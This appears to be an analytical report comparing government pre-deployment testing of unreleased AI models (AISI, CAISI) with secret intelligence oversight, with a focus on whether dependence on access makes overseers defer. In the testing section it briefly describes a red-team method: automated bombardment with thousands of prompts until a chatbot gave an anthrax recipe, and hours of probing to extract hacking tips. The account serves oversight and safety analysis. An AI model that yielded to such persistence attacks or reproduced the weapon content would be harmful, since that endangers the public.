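# Confidential government testing of unreleased AI models, compared with cleared intelligence oversight

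## Two kinds of confidential oversight

Since 2023 the governments of the United Kingdom and the United States have each run a small office that tests advanced AI models before their developers release them to the public, a practice called pre-deployment testing. The models come from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose systems. These companies take part voluntarily and provide their models in confidence.

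Legislators who supervise intelligence agencies have worked in a similar position for about fifty years. They do not control which secrets they may see, for how long or with whose help, or what they may say afterwards, and mostly they may not repeat what they learn. The comparison is useful mainly because the intelligence committees have a long record, some of it unflattering, while the AI offices are too new to have much of one.

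### The British and American testing offices

The British office began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That November they made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has over 100 technical staff. The government has backed it with £360 million, according to the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Ministers promised another £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

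The American office has had three names. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department (NIST, 2024). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports his reason, that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security measures. Since autumn 2026 the office has been called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of its official NIST page. Most writing about the office still calls it CAISI, so this report uses that name for all three periods.

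CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The funding ratios differ, but both imply that the £360 million covers several years, since as an annual sum it would be nearly fifty times CAISI's budget. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

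Neither office licenses models. The British office's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says the institute "is not a regulator", takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not certify any system as safe. In the United States, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing because none of the bills to grant it had passed.

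President Trump's June 2026 executive order on testing did not change this position. Companies may give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release (an earlier draft allowed up to 90). Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the clause that bars using the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials also can't use the review to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

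The Commerce Department did block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026 by imposing export controls on them. CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before it went offline, and Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. The US government can therefore stop a model, but its testers have no power to do so, and nobody is required to act on their findings.

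### A pre-deployment test, step by step

Government testing of an unreleased model starts with an agreement with its developer. In 2023 the leading companies promised the British prime minister that the Taskforce would have priority access to their systems, but the UK government could say only that it would "seek" the same for the new institute. CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which gave it agreements with all five companies that Tom's Hardware counts as major frontier labs. Such agreements normally include nondisclosure terms, which forbid the tester to reveal what it learned without the developer's consent. The June 2026 order also makes government access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, according to the text quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive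 Order* (2026).

Test results depend heavily on which version of a model testers can access. Publicly sold models have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who asks one for help with a weapon and gets a refusal learns something about the refusals but very little about the model's knowledge. To measure full capability, testers want a helpful-only model, which is a version without that training. CAISI says developers "frequently" provide it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, but this doesn't always happen, and the choice is the developer's. The New York Times found that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained.

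The testing has roughly two aims, to find out what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. To test capabilities, AISI has set models a simulated 32-step corporate network attack, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. To test safeguards, four AISI staff asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax while The New York Times watched. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a full recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. CAISI can also call in evaluators from elsewhere in government through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security, and its agreements allow for work in classified settings.

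Government testers have little time to examine a model before its release. The June 2026 order allows at most 30 days. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, but that is not necessarily how long its testers had access.

Testers share their results privately with the developer. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the group that simulates attacks), said of developers, "They try to fix it, report something back to us." CAISI refers to "voluntary product improvements", and no rule requires a developer to change anything in response to the findings.

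Any publication comes last. The office may issue a report, or the developer may mention the tests in its system card, the document in which a company describes a new model and its risks. Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. AISI publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that remained unreleased. It stopped publishing its assessments in June on instructions from the White House.

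### Clearance and the cleared overseers

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and the most sensitive intelligence is kept in separate compartments that each require further approval. To see particular information, a cleared person must also need it for their job, and the agency that holds it usually decides whether they do.

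Elected members of Congress get access to classified material through their office and committee seats, without vetting or a clearance. Their staff must hold clearances, and executive agencies conduct the background investigations. A "cleared overseer" here means a legislator, staff member or inspector who may see classified material in order to supervise an intelligence agency.

Two congressional committees do most of this oversight. The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence (SSCI) in 1976, after a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church exposed assassination plots and domestic spying. The House followed with its Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in 1977. The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed". Covert actions are operations in which the United States intends to hide its role.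 In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice of them to the Gang of Eight: the two party leaders in each chamber, plus the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) dates from 1994 and became a committee of Parliament under the Justice and Security Act 2013. Its nine members come from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. They examine the work of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and the Official Secrets Act requires them to keep it secret.

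A classified briefing usually takes place in a secure room, with phones left outside. Agency officials present documents, and the members ask questions. Cleared staff may sit in unless the agency or the White House has restricted the session. Notes stay in the building, and the officials sometimes take the documents away with them. Afterwards, members can't check what they heard with outside experts or with colleagues who were not included, and they can't cite it to explain a later vote to their constituents.

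### The arrangements side by side

| | AISI and CAISI | Congressional committees | ISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | The developer | The agencies, under a legal duty; the president can narrow notice of covert action | The agencies, under a legal duty; a minister can refuse |
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements | National Security Act 1947 as amended; rules of each chamber | Justice and Security Act 2013 |
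| Whom the overseer may consult | Government colleagues; outsiders only as the agreement allows | Fellow members and cleared staff; fewer people on the most sensitive matters | Fellow members and the committee's vetted staff |
| What it may publish | What the agreement and its own ministers allow | Unclassified reports; secrets only after declassification or a formal disclosure procedure | Reports to Parliament, minus what the prime minister removes as damaging |
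| What it can do if refused | Complain, or go without | Issue a subpoena, cut funds, hold up Senate confirmations | Report the refusal to Parliament |

The bottom row probably matters most. A frontier developer can legally refuse a tester, but an intelligence agency that withholds information from its oversight committee may well be breaking the law, and the committee also has a say in its budget. At least on paper, AI testers depend much more than intelligence committees on the cooperation of those they oversee.

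A developer is also a private firm with competitors, and much of what it wants to keep secret is commercial, such as a launch date or a weakness that a rival could advertise. Every week of delay may cost it sales. It might not share its next model with a testing office that leaked or was slow. Intelligence agencies instead guard sources and methods, and they have no commercial rivals or product launches.

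Then there is the branch of government. AISI and CAISI belong to the executive, whereas the committees belong to a legislature, and the executive has its own wishes about AI. CAISI's list of tasks has it acting as industry's "primary point of contact" in Washington and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its officials have lately had to report informally to an office of the White House, Associated Press was told by two former officials. In Britain, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AISI in November 2026 to publish a letter in which its directors had briefed him on growing risks, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced. That made for more openness, but the decision was still a politician's. If a testing office goes easy on a company, then, the cause may be its own minister, with the company's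 control of access having nothing to do with it. (Some cleared overseers share this problem. An inspector general at the CIA works inside the executive too, and in that respect is a closer relative of the AI testers than any senator is.)

Testers can check what they are told more directly than senators can. A senator in a secure room hears about an agency's actions from the people who took them, but AISI can run the model thousands of times and quickly check a developer's assurance that the safeguards hold. Its checks still depend on which version the developer supplies and how long AISI can use it.

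The testers are also not very independent of the industry, because they need expertise that comes from it. AISI recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Apart from senior leaders, it pays staff at most £145,000 a year, and many of them have turned down multimillion-dollar packages. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to return to the industry. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest.

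### Whether dependence makes overseers defer

The question to test is whether overseers come to defer to the bodies they oversee when they depend on those bodies for access. Deference here means accepting the overseen body's account or wishes without the scrutiny that the overseer's mandate requires. Agreement alone isn't evidence of deference, because outsiders can't tell whether a tester reported that a model was harmless after a thorough check or to avoid making trouble. A company's support for a tester is also ambiguous. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI when the White House was sidelining it, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and a company might do that because it values a rigorous tester or because it has found an undemanding one.

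No single kind of evidence solves this problem. Theories of capture, the gradual shift of oversight towards the interests of the overseen, explain why dependence might produce deference, but they don't establish how large the effect is, and some of the incentives they describe would reduce it. Statutes and agreements define what an overseer may do, which can be very different from what it does, and most of the AI agreements are unpublished. Case histories come closest to showing actual behaviour, but they are a badly skewed sample, because most became public through a leak, a scandal or a quarrel, and an overseer that quietly went along for twenty years leaves historians very little evidence.

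Counts and surveys can also cover the uneventful years, but they measure proxies, such as how many staff came from the agencies or how often a test report mentions a limit on access. A report that mentions many limits may come from a candid tester or from one who was given little access. Only experiments can separate cause from coincidence, by changing who picks and pays the auditor and keeping everything else the same. Nobody has run one on an intelligence committee or an AI institute, so the experimental evidence comes from auditors in other fields, whose clients control their fees rather than their access to secrets.

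## Theories of why confidential access might produce deference

Scholars developed most of the theory of capture by studying regulators such as bank supervisors and transport commissions, which can give orders to the companies they oversee. AISI and CAISI can't give orders, and the intelligence committees oversee other parts of government, so the theories need some adjustment to fit either case. The theories also differ on why an overseer might defer: because it gains from doing so, because it can't check what it is told, because it likes and admires the people it oversees, or because it fears losing access. A remedy for one of these causes may not address the others.

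### Material interest

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry that can use the government's power to coerce, which companies lack, can profit from it, above all by keeping out new competitors. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. Stigler also compared state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s and found that they tended to be tighter where railroads' average hauls were short and trucks took the most business from them.

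Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in the online magazine ProMarket criticizes his phrase "as a rule" as an overclaim. Later writers described how individual officials might gain. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) lists the usual channels of capture besides bribery: an agency may depend on the firms for its funds, legislators whom the firms support may pressure it, and its staff may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry.

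The prospect of a job is the incentive that best fits AI testers, many of whom could earn far more at a developer. If the theory is right, they should go easiest on the companies they most hope to join. But a company might prefer to hire the tester who found its worst flaws, which would give testers a reason to be thorough. Members of Congress have less to gain. Service on the House Intelligence Committee "likely offers no help" with the interests of members' districts, according to a committee report quoted by the political scientist Amy Zegart in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*.

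A testing office can help a developer reassure the public even if it has no power to keep competitors out. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president, for a similar reason, not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission enforcing the act satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

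"Corrosive capture" is when an industry gets oversight weakened, whereas Stigler worried about industries using regulation to keep competitors out. In a testing office, corrosive capture might mean that staff drop a test, soften a finding or never publish a report.

Companies can influence officials with threats as well as rewards. Carpenter and Moss cite models in which an official wants to serve the public but fears that the industry will retaliate politically or in court. Fear of losing access to a developer's next model could likewise make a government tester defer to the company, even if the tester is not corrupt and wants nothing else from it.

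### Dependence on the overseen body's information

An honest overseer may defer to a firm because it has no other source of information. Kwak quotes another legal scholar, Nicholas Bagley, on agencies that act in good faith but depend on firms' information and lack the means to review it sceptically. CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative*, a study of financial regulation, similarly argues that regulators have to deal with firms constantly because the firms know more, and that it is hard to say objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting. Too much information can also lead an overseer to defer. Wendy Wagner, whom Kwak also cites, described how interest groups flood agencies with complex material because the law obliges the agencies to consider all of it.

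Under this theory, overseers would defer on matters they can't check. AI testers would be hard to fool about capabilities they can measure, but easier to fool about what they know only from the developer, such as how it trained the model or whether it will release the version they tested. Members of an intelligence committee can check much less for themselves, and few arrive with relevant experience. Zegart found that only 2 of the 535 members of the 111th Congress (2009–2011) had worked in an intelligence agency, whereas typically a third or more of the members of the armed services committees have military experience. She also cites Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, who said that learning the basics usually "exhausts half" of a member's eight-year term on the committee.

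Zegart attributes weak congressional oversight of intelligence mainly to electoral incentives and committee rules rather than capture. Voters seldom reward expertise in intelligence, so legislators have little reason to acquire it, and for decades both chambers limited how long members could serve on the committees. A senator may therefore ask weak questions because they are uninformed or busy with other work, even without pressure from the CIA. These explanations have to be ruled out before deference can be attributed to the terms of access. That is easier for AI testers, who don't run for election and whose job is to know the subject.

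### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak's own theory, cultural capture, concerns influence that works without bribes or good arguments. To explain why American bank regulators had so often sided with the banks before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, he argued that regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, or people in their social networks.

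He draws much of his evidence from experiments and from studies of ordinary behaviour:

- **Identity.** Trainee officers in the Swiss army, whom the army had assigned to platoons at random, trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others.
- **Status.** Researchers awarded some participants a "star", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.
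- **Relationships.** Supermarket cashiers' productivity depended on that of the colleagues who stood behind them and could watch them work, but only if they often shared shifts.

He also tells of a bank executive who mistook a visitor for an official of the new consumer protection bureau and introduced himself. "No, I'm one of you," replied the visitor, who worked for the bank's regular regulator.

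None of these studies involved trained inspectors doing their jobs, so they show that the tendencies exist but not how strong they are in an overseer. Kwak expects the strongest effects where regulators resemble the industry's people and know them socially, where the industry has high status and a purpose that regulators share, and where the issues are technical. AI testing fits this description well. AISI recruits from the developers, and several developers present safe AI as their mission. Intelligence overseers also share the agencies' purpose, but a senator is less likely to be in awe of a CIA official than a young engineer is of a famous laboratory.

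An overseer's identity can also protect against deference. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. If an AI tester thinks of himself as a hacker and his colleagues admire people who break models, he gains status by finding flaws.

If cultural capture is the main cause of deference, a legal right to access won't prevent it, because guaranteed access doesn't change a tester's friendships. The theory is very hard to test. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak conceded that he couldn't isolate the effect, because regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them. Surveys can ask overseers whom they identify with, but the answers don't show what the overseers would otherwise have decided.

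### Being let into a secret

In 2009 Steve Randy Waldman, a finance blogger, attended a meeting with senior officials at the US Treasury. He left "flattered and grateful" and more sympathetic to them, and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". According to Kwak, cookies were the only material benefit that people received from attending such meetings. Kwak uses the story to illustrate how relationships influence people, but the invitation itself seems to have contributed to Waldman's change in attitude.

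Secrets may add to this effect. Knowing a secret sets an overseer apart from everyone who doesn't, and he keeps that distinction only as long as the briefings continue. He may also come to discount outside critics, because they haven't seen the secret material and can't point out errors in it. Kwak's evidence concerns the wealth, glamour and academic pedigree of finance, not secrecy. Secrets might instead make overseers more suspicious, since they learn of failures that outsiders never hear about.

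If the prestige of knowing secrets contributes to deference, deference should grow as fewer people are briefed, and the Gang of Eight should be more deferential than a full intelligence committee. The information theory leads to the same prediction, because the smallest briefings usually exclude staff as well. Deference in the Gang of Eight therefore wouldn't show whether its members felt flattered or lacked staff help.

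### Police patrols and fire alarms

Overseers often rely on other people to tell them that something is wrong. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to watch government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for trouble itself by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings (examples from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that help citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies, and acts on their complaints.

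McCubbins and Schwartz thought it sensible for Congress to rely mostly on alarms, because patrols are expensive. The Wilson Center's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* discusses later data from the political scientist Joel Aberbach, which suggested that patrols had become more common than alarms, at least in the areas of domestic policy he studied.

Secrecy prevents most outsiders from alerting legislators to problems. A person under secret surveillance usually doesn't know it and so can't complain to a senator. Campaigners can't organise against a programme they have never heard of. Zegart notes that defence contractors lobby openly for fighter planes but lobby much less, and privately, over spy satellites. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 1996 that intelligence "has no natural advocates in the public at large".

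A cleared overseer therefore has to patrol for problems, which takes staff, time and expertise, and hardly anyone can check its work. If a bank regulator misses a fraud, a customer or a newspaper may expose the regulator's failure along with the bank's. A cleared overseer is much less likely to be exposed this way. It also hears fewer opposing views, because nearly everyone who speaks at a classified briefing represents the organization being overseen. Ordinary regulation can be lopsided too. As a sign of this, Kwak cites a 2011 estimate by the head of the US derivatives regulator that large institutions and corporations accounted for more than 90 percent of 475 recent meetings.

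AI testing usually involves a shorter period of secrecy than intelligence oversight. Once a developer releases a model, users, academics and rival companies can try it and will probably find any obvious flaw that the official testers ignored. Testers are therefore likely to take the most care over flaws that outsiders can reproduce. They are less likely to be found out if they are lenient with a helpful-only version, which the public never gets, or with a model that the developer uses only internally.

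### A worked example of repeated access

The fear of losing access is easy to put into numbers. The example that follows is the author's own illustration, and all its figures are invented. Suppose that access to a developer's models is worth 1 to a testing office in each period. The office values access in the next period at 0.8, in the one after that at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so on. All future access is then worth

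0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Now suppose that a harsh public report raises the risk of permanent exclusion by 0.3. The expected loss from publishing is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the office publishes a finding only if it values publication at more than 1.2.

Nobody in this example lies. The office still publishes a grave finding, worth perhaps 5, but does not publish the middling ones. The developer doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the office only has to believe that the risk exists. And since the risk comes from publishing, the office can be as severe as it likes in private.

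The cost changes with the circumstances:

| Situation | Future access at risk | Added risk of losing it | Cost of a harsh report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can withdraw all access | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| The same, but the office values each next period at 0.9 | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| The same, but the office values each next period at 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The law guarantees 60 percent of the access | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
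| The law guarantees all of it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer needs the tester's good opinion | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

An office that plans for the long run has more reason to defer than one that expects to close next year, because it has more future access to protect.

An office with a full legal right to access can publish any finding it thinks worth publishing without risking that access. A partial right helps less. For instance, a law might guarantee access to the public version of a model but leave access to the helpful-only version to the developer's goodwill.

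A developer's own needs can protect the office's access nearly as well as a law. If customers and the government expect an official test, they would think badly of a company that threw the testers out. Exclusion would then hurt the developer, perhaps more than the harsh report did, so the office has less to fear. The office may even gain from candour. A good report is worth little from a tester that never gives a bad one, so a harsh report might raise the value of each later period from 1 to 1.1. With a 95 percent chance of keeping its access, the office can then expect 0.95 × 4.4 = 4.18 over four later periods, more than the 4 it would have had by keeping quiet.

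This protection depends on the developer needing this tester. If the developer can take its model to another government or a private evaluator, it can seek a favorable opinion there, and the risk rises again.

### The case for trust

There is a reasonable argument that overseers learn more when they depend on goodwill. An overseer with legal powers can demand whatever it knows to ask for, but an engineer who trusts a tester may also mention an odd result that no formal demand would have covered. If a company expects everything to become public, its staff have good reason to write less down and bring lawyers to meetings.

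Kwak worries about close ties but accepts that they may promote useful sharing of information. He cites Nolan McCarty's work, in which an agency may learn more from a firm's behaviour when the two want similar things. On this view, friendliness can be a sign that oversight works, and critics may mistake cooperation for capture.

Effective oversight can also be invisible. Zegart notes that officials sometimes abandon a plan because they imagine having to defend it at a congressional hearing, a prospect some of them call "the threat of the green felt table". Counts of hearings miss this effect. Similarly, a developer may fix a weakness after a private warning from AISI, while the public sees only a bland paragraph in a system card. Because the same paragraph could appear after deferential testing, it doesn't show whether the oversight was effective.

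A tester that uses trust well should differ from a captured one in its private dealings with the developer, including reports that outsiders rarely see. It will keep asking for things the developer would rather not give, and its private reports will lead to repairs, whereas a captured tester will stop asking awkward questions and its private reports will also become milder.

Both theories may be right. If confidentiality doubles the value of access in the worked example from 1 to 2 per period, future access is worth 8, and a harsh report reduces that value by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The office runs better tests and has more reason to keep quiet about them. Whether the public gains depends mostly on how many of the unpublished findings the developer acts on.

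### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily, and their standard of proof is deliberately strict. In their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges it should therefore:

1. give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
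2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither a motive nor a benefit to the industry is sufficient proof. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a son who argued bitterly with his father a few days before the father was murdered. Investigators might reasonably suspect the son, but the argument alone would hardly be enough to convict him.

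The definition refers to industry, but they say that other interests, such as labour unions, can also capture a regulator. Extending the definition to an intelligence agency is a further step but seems reasonable. The case histories, counts and experiments below all have to meet this standard.

The public interest is easier to define for the intelligence committees than for the AI testers. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket looking at how statutes represent the public interest. American law requires that the committees be "fully and currently informed", so a committee that contentedly accepts less has departed from its mandate. AISI has only a founding document to guide it. CAISI's tasks include acting as industry's main contact in Washington, so a lenient report might be what its superiors want.

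Showing that an overseer's conduct has shifted requires something to compare it with. The best comparison would probably be a report on the same model by a tester who didn't depend on the developer. Other options are a draft the overseer wrote before the developer commented, or the overseer's work before and after a developer threatened to withdraw.

Intent is the most debatable requirement. In the worked example, the tester keeps quiet out of fear, and the developer may have done nothing. Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call that capture, though the public loses the same findings either way. They apply the same standard to cultural capture and accept that they may miss real cases. Kwak replies, in effect, that an influence can exist even if nobody can prove it, and that rules against bribery alone leave regulators exposed to other kinds of influence.

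An overseer defers when it skips scrutiny that its mandate requires, whatever the reason. Calling this capture also requires evidence that the body it oversees set out to cause the deference, such as a message in which a developer makes further access conditional on a softer report.

Even proven capture varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public still benefits from the regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced it. A testing office that suppressed a few findings but got developers to fix most of the flaws it found would be weakly captured, and closing it would make things worse. An office that endorsed models it had hardly examined might do more harm than having no office.

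## What the law lets intelligence overseers see, and whom they may consult

In the worked example, a testing office with a full legal right to access could publish a harsh report without risking that access. Intelligence committees have such legal rights, and the laws specify how far they go, who may refuse a request and who settles disagreements. A committee's actual access may differ from what the law provides, because it may leave strong powers unused or get most of what it wants by asking, even if its powers are weak.

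### The American duty to inform

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* (2015) require the president to ensure that the congressional intelligence committees know about the country's intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned, and to report illegal activities promptly. The law does not require the committees to approve an operation before it starts.

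The wording of the duty, "fully and currently informed", comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* explains that the sponsors wanted agency heads to volunteer information as well as answer requests. This matters because legislators can hardly ask about a programme they have never heard of.

However, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* imposes the duty on agency heads only "to the extent consistent with due regard for" protecting secrets about "sensitive intelligence sources and methods or other exceptionally sensitive matters". The duty to report covert actions has the same qualification. Sources are often informants, and methods are techniques for collecting secrets, such as a way into a foreign computer network. Most intelligence work involves one or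 the other, so an agency that read the clause broadly could withhold almost anything.

Congress tried to rule out that reading. The act gives no authority to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. But the Senate report on the 1980 version accepted that officials might withhold some sensitive aspects of an operation in "extremely rare circumstances". Before the Senate confirmed him as Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper took the position that the director had some choice over how to tell the committees about an extremely sensitive matter, but not over whether to tell them.

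None of these provisions names anyone to settle a dispute. The agency that holds the secret applies the clause first, and a committee can object only if it finds out that something is missing.

### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

The rules for covert action are more detailed. The president must approve a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must normally report the finding to both committees before the operation begins. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* lets the president alone decide whether the circumstances justify reporting it only to the Gang of Eight.

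The idea of telling a smaller group came from an overseer. In 1980 President Carter did not tell the committees in advance about an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Birch Bayh, who chaired the SSCI, was furious, but he suggested that future presidents could tell a few members, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure later that year. Bayh was offering to give up most members' access to make it more likely that someone would be told. This was a reasonable bargain with presidents who might otherwise tell nobody, though it may also look like deference.

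The Senate committee's leaders also negotiated and signed an informal agreement with the CIA's director, William Casey, on how he would report covert actions. It became known as the Casey Accords. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the two sides added a clause in 1986 that required notice before an operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time. President Reagan had reportedly signed a finding several months earlier that authorized secret missile transfers to Iran. The senators did not know this when they negotiated the clause. In form, the accords were closer to an AI developer's testing agreement than to a statute.

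In 1991, after the Iran arms sales scandal, members of both chambers wrote in a conference report that presidents should use the Gang of Eight only for actions of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life". Congress did not put those words in the statute.

A president can still withhold advance notice from everyone, but must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* notes that a president who gives no advance notice apparently can't limit the later notice to the Gang of Eight. The two branches also disagree about what "timely" means. The 1991 conference report took it to mean within a few days. President George H. W. Bush said he expected to give notice that quickly, but claimed constitutional authority to wait longer.

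### The 2010 amendments

In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to take the decision away from the president. Its version of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2010 would have replaced the Gang of Eight rule with procedures written by the committees themselves. The White House threatened a veto, and the House eventually accepted the Senate's milder changes, which became law in October 2010. Under them:

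- The president must give his reasons for a restricted notice in writing.
- He must tell all members of the committees that a restricted notice exists and give them a general description of it.
- After 180 days he must show the finding to all members or explain why the restriction is still essential.
- He must report significant changes to an operation in writing, and keep a record of which members he informed and when.
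- Agencies must provide the legal basis for an intelligence activity if a committee asks for it.

Each new explanation restarts the 180-day limit, and the law sets no maximum number of renewals. Under the U.S. Code, the explanation goes only to the Gang of Eight, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as going to all committee members.

The general description may have helped ordinary members more. A senator left out of a briefing now learns that it took place and can press for details, though the president decides how much to include in the description.

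### Restrictions that no statute contains

Many of the restrictions that legislators complain about come from practice:

| | Statute | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Taking notes | No ban | Members report that they could not take notes |
| Bringing staff or lawyers | No rule on access for cleared staff | Officials have kept them out of some briefings and admitted staff directors to others |
| Telling committee colleagues | Arguably no ban | Leaders have mostly kept restricted briefings to themselves |
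| Sensitive programmes other than covert action | A duty to inform the committees, with the qualification for sources and methods | Officials often brief only the "Gang of Four" |

The Gang of Four consists of the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Agencies brief them orally, mostly about sensitive intelligence-collection programmes. The Congressional Research Service found no basis for this procedure in statute or in either committee's rules, although the committees' leaders had generally accepted it. The service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) describes some restricted notifications, apparently those to the Gang of Four, as briefings without a written record or notetaking.

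Most of the evidence about these restrictions comes from the members. In a 2006 letter to President George W. Bush about a surveillance programme discussed in a later section, Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that members of the Gang of Eight couldn't take notes, consult their counsel or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired the committee, said he couldn't bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings because the administration and the agencies "called the shots".

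The sponsors of the 1980 law had intended the eight leaders to decide when to inform the full committees, and the committees to write the procedures, according to Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules. Congressional participants said the executive branch had insisted on whatever procedures existed.

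Leaders sometimes used their freedom to share restricted information. Bayh recalled that he and his vice chairman, Barry Goldwater, agreed to keep some of it to themselves and pass other items on to the whole committee. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* suggested that the amendment the White House was threatening to veto might therefore be unnecessary.

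If leaders were legally free to consult their colleagues and usually didn't, the statute can't explain why. They may have agreed that the information was too dangerous to share, or they may have feared that officials would tell them less next time, which would be deference of the kind in the worked example. The legal texts are consistent with both explanations.

### The agencies' case for restriction

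Officials argue that every additional person who knows about an operation increases the risk of a leak, and that a leak can get people killed. A senior Republican on Bayh's committee made the same argument when he defended Carter's silence about the rescue: "The more people you tell, the more danger there is of losing life."

Before he became CIA director, Leon Panetta told senators that it might be prudent to inform only the committees' leaders when disclosure would endanger lives. He promised to discuss with those leaders how to handle the information and when to brief the other members, so the restriction would be temporary and the leaders would help set its terms.

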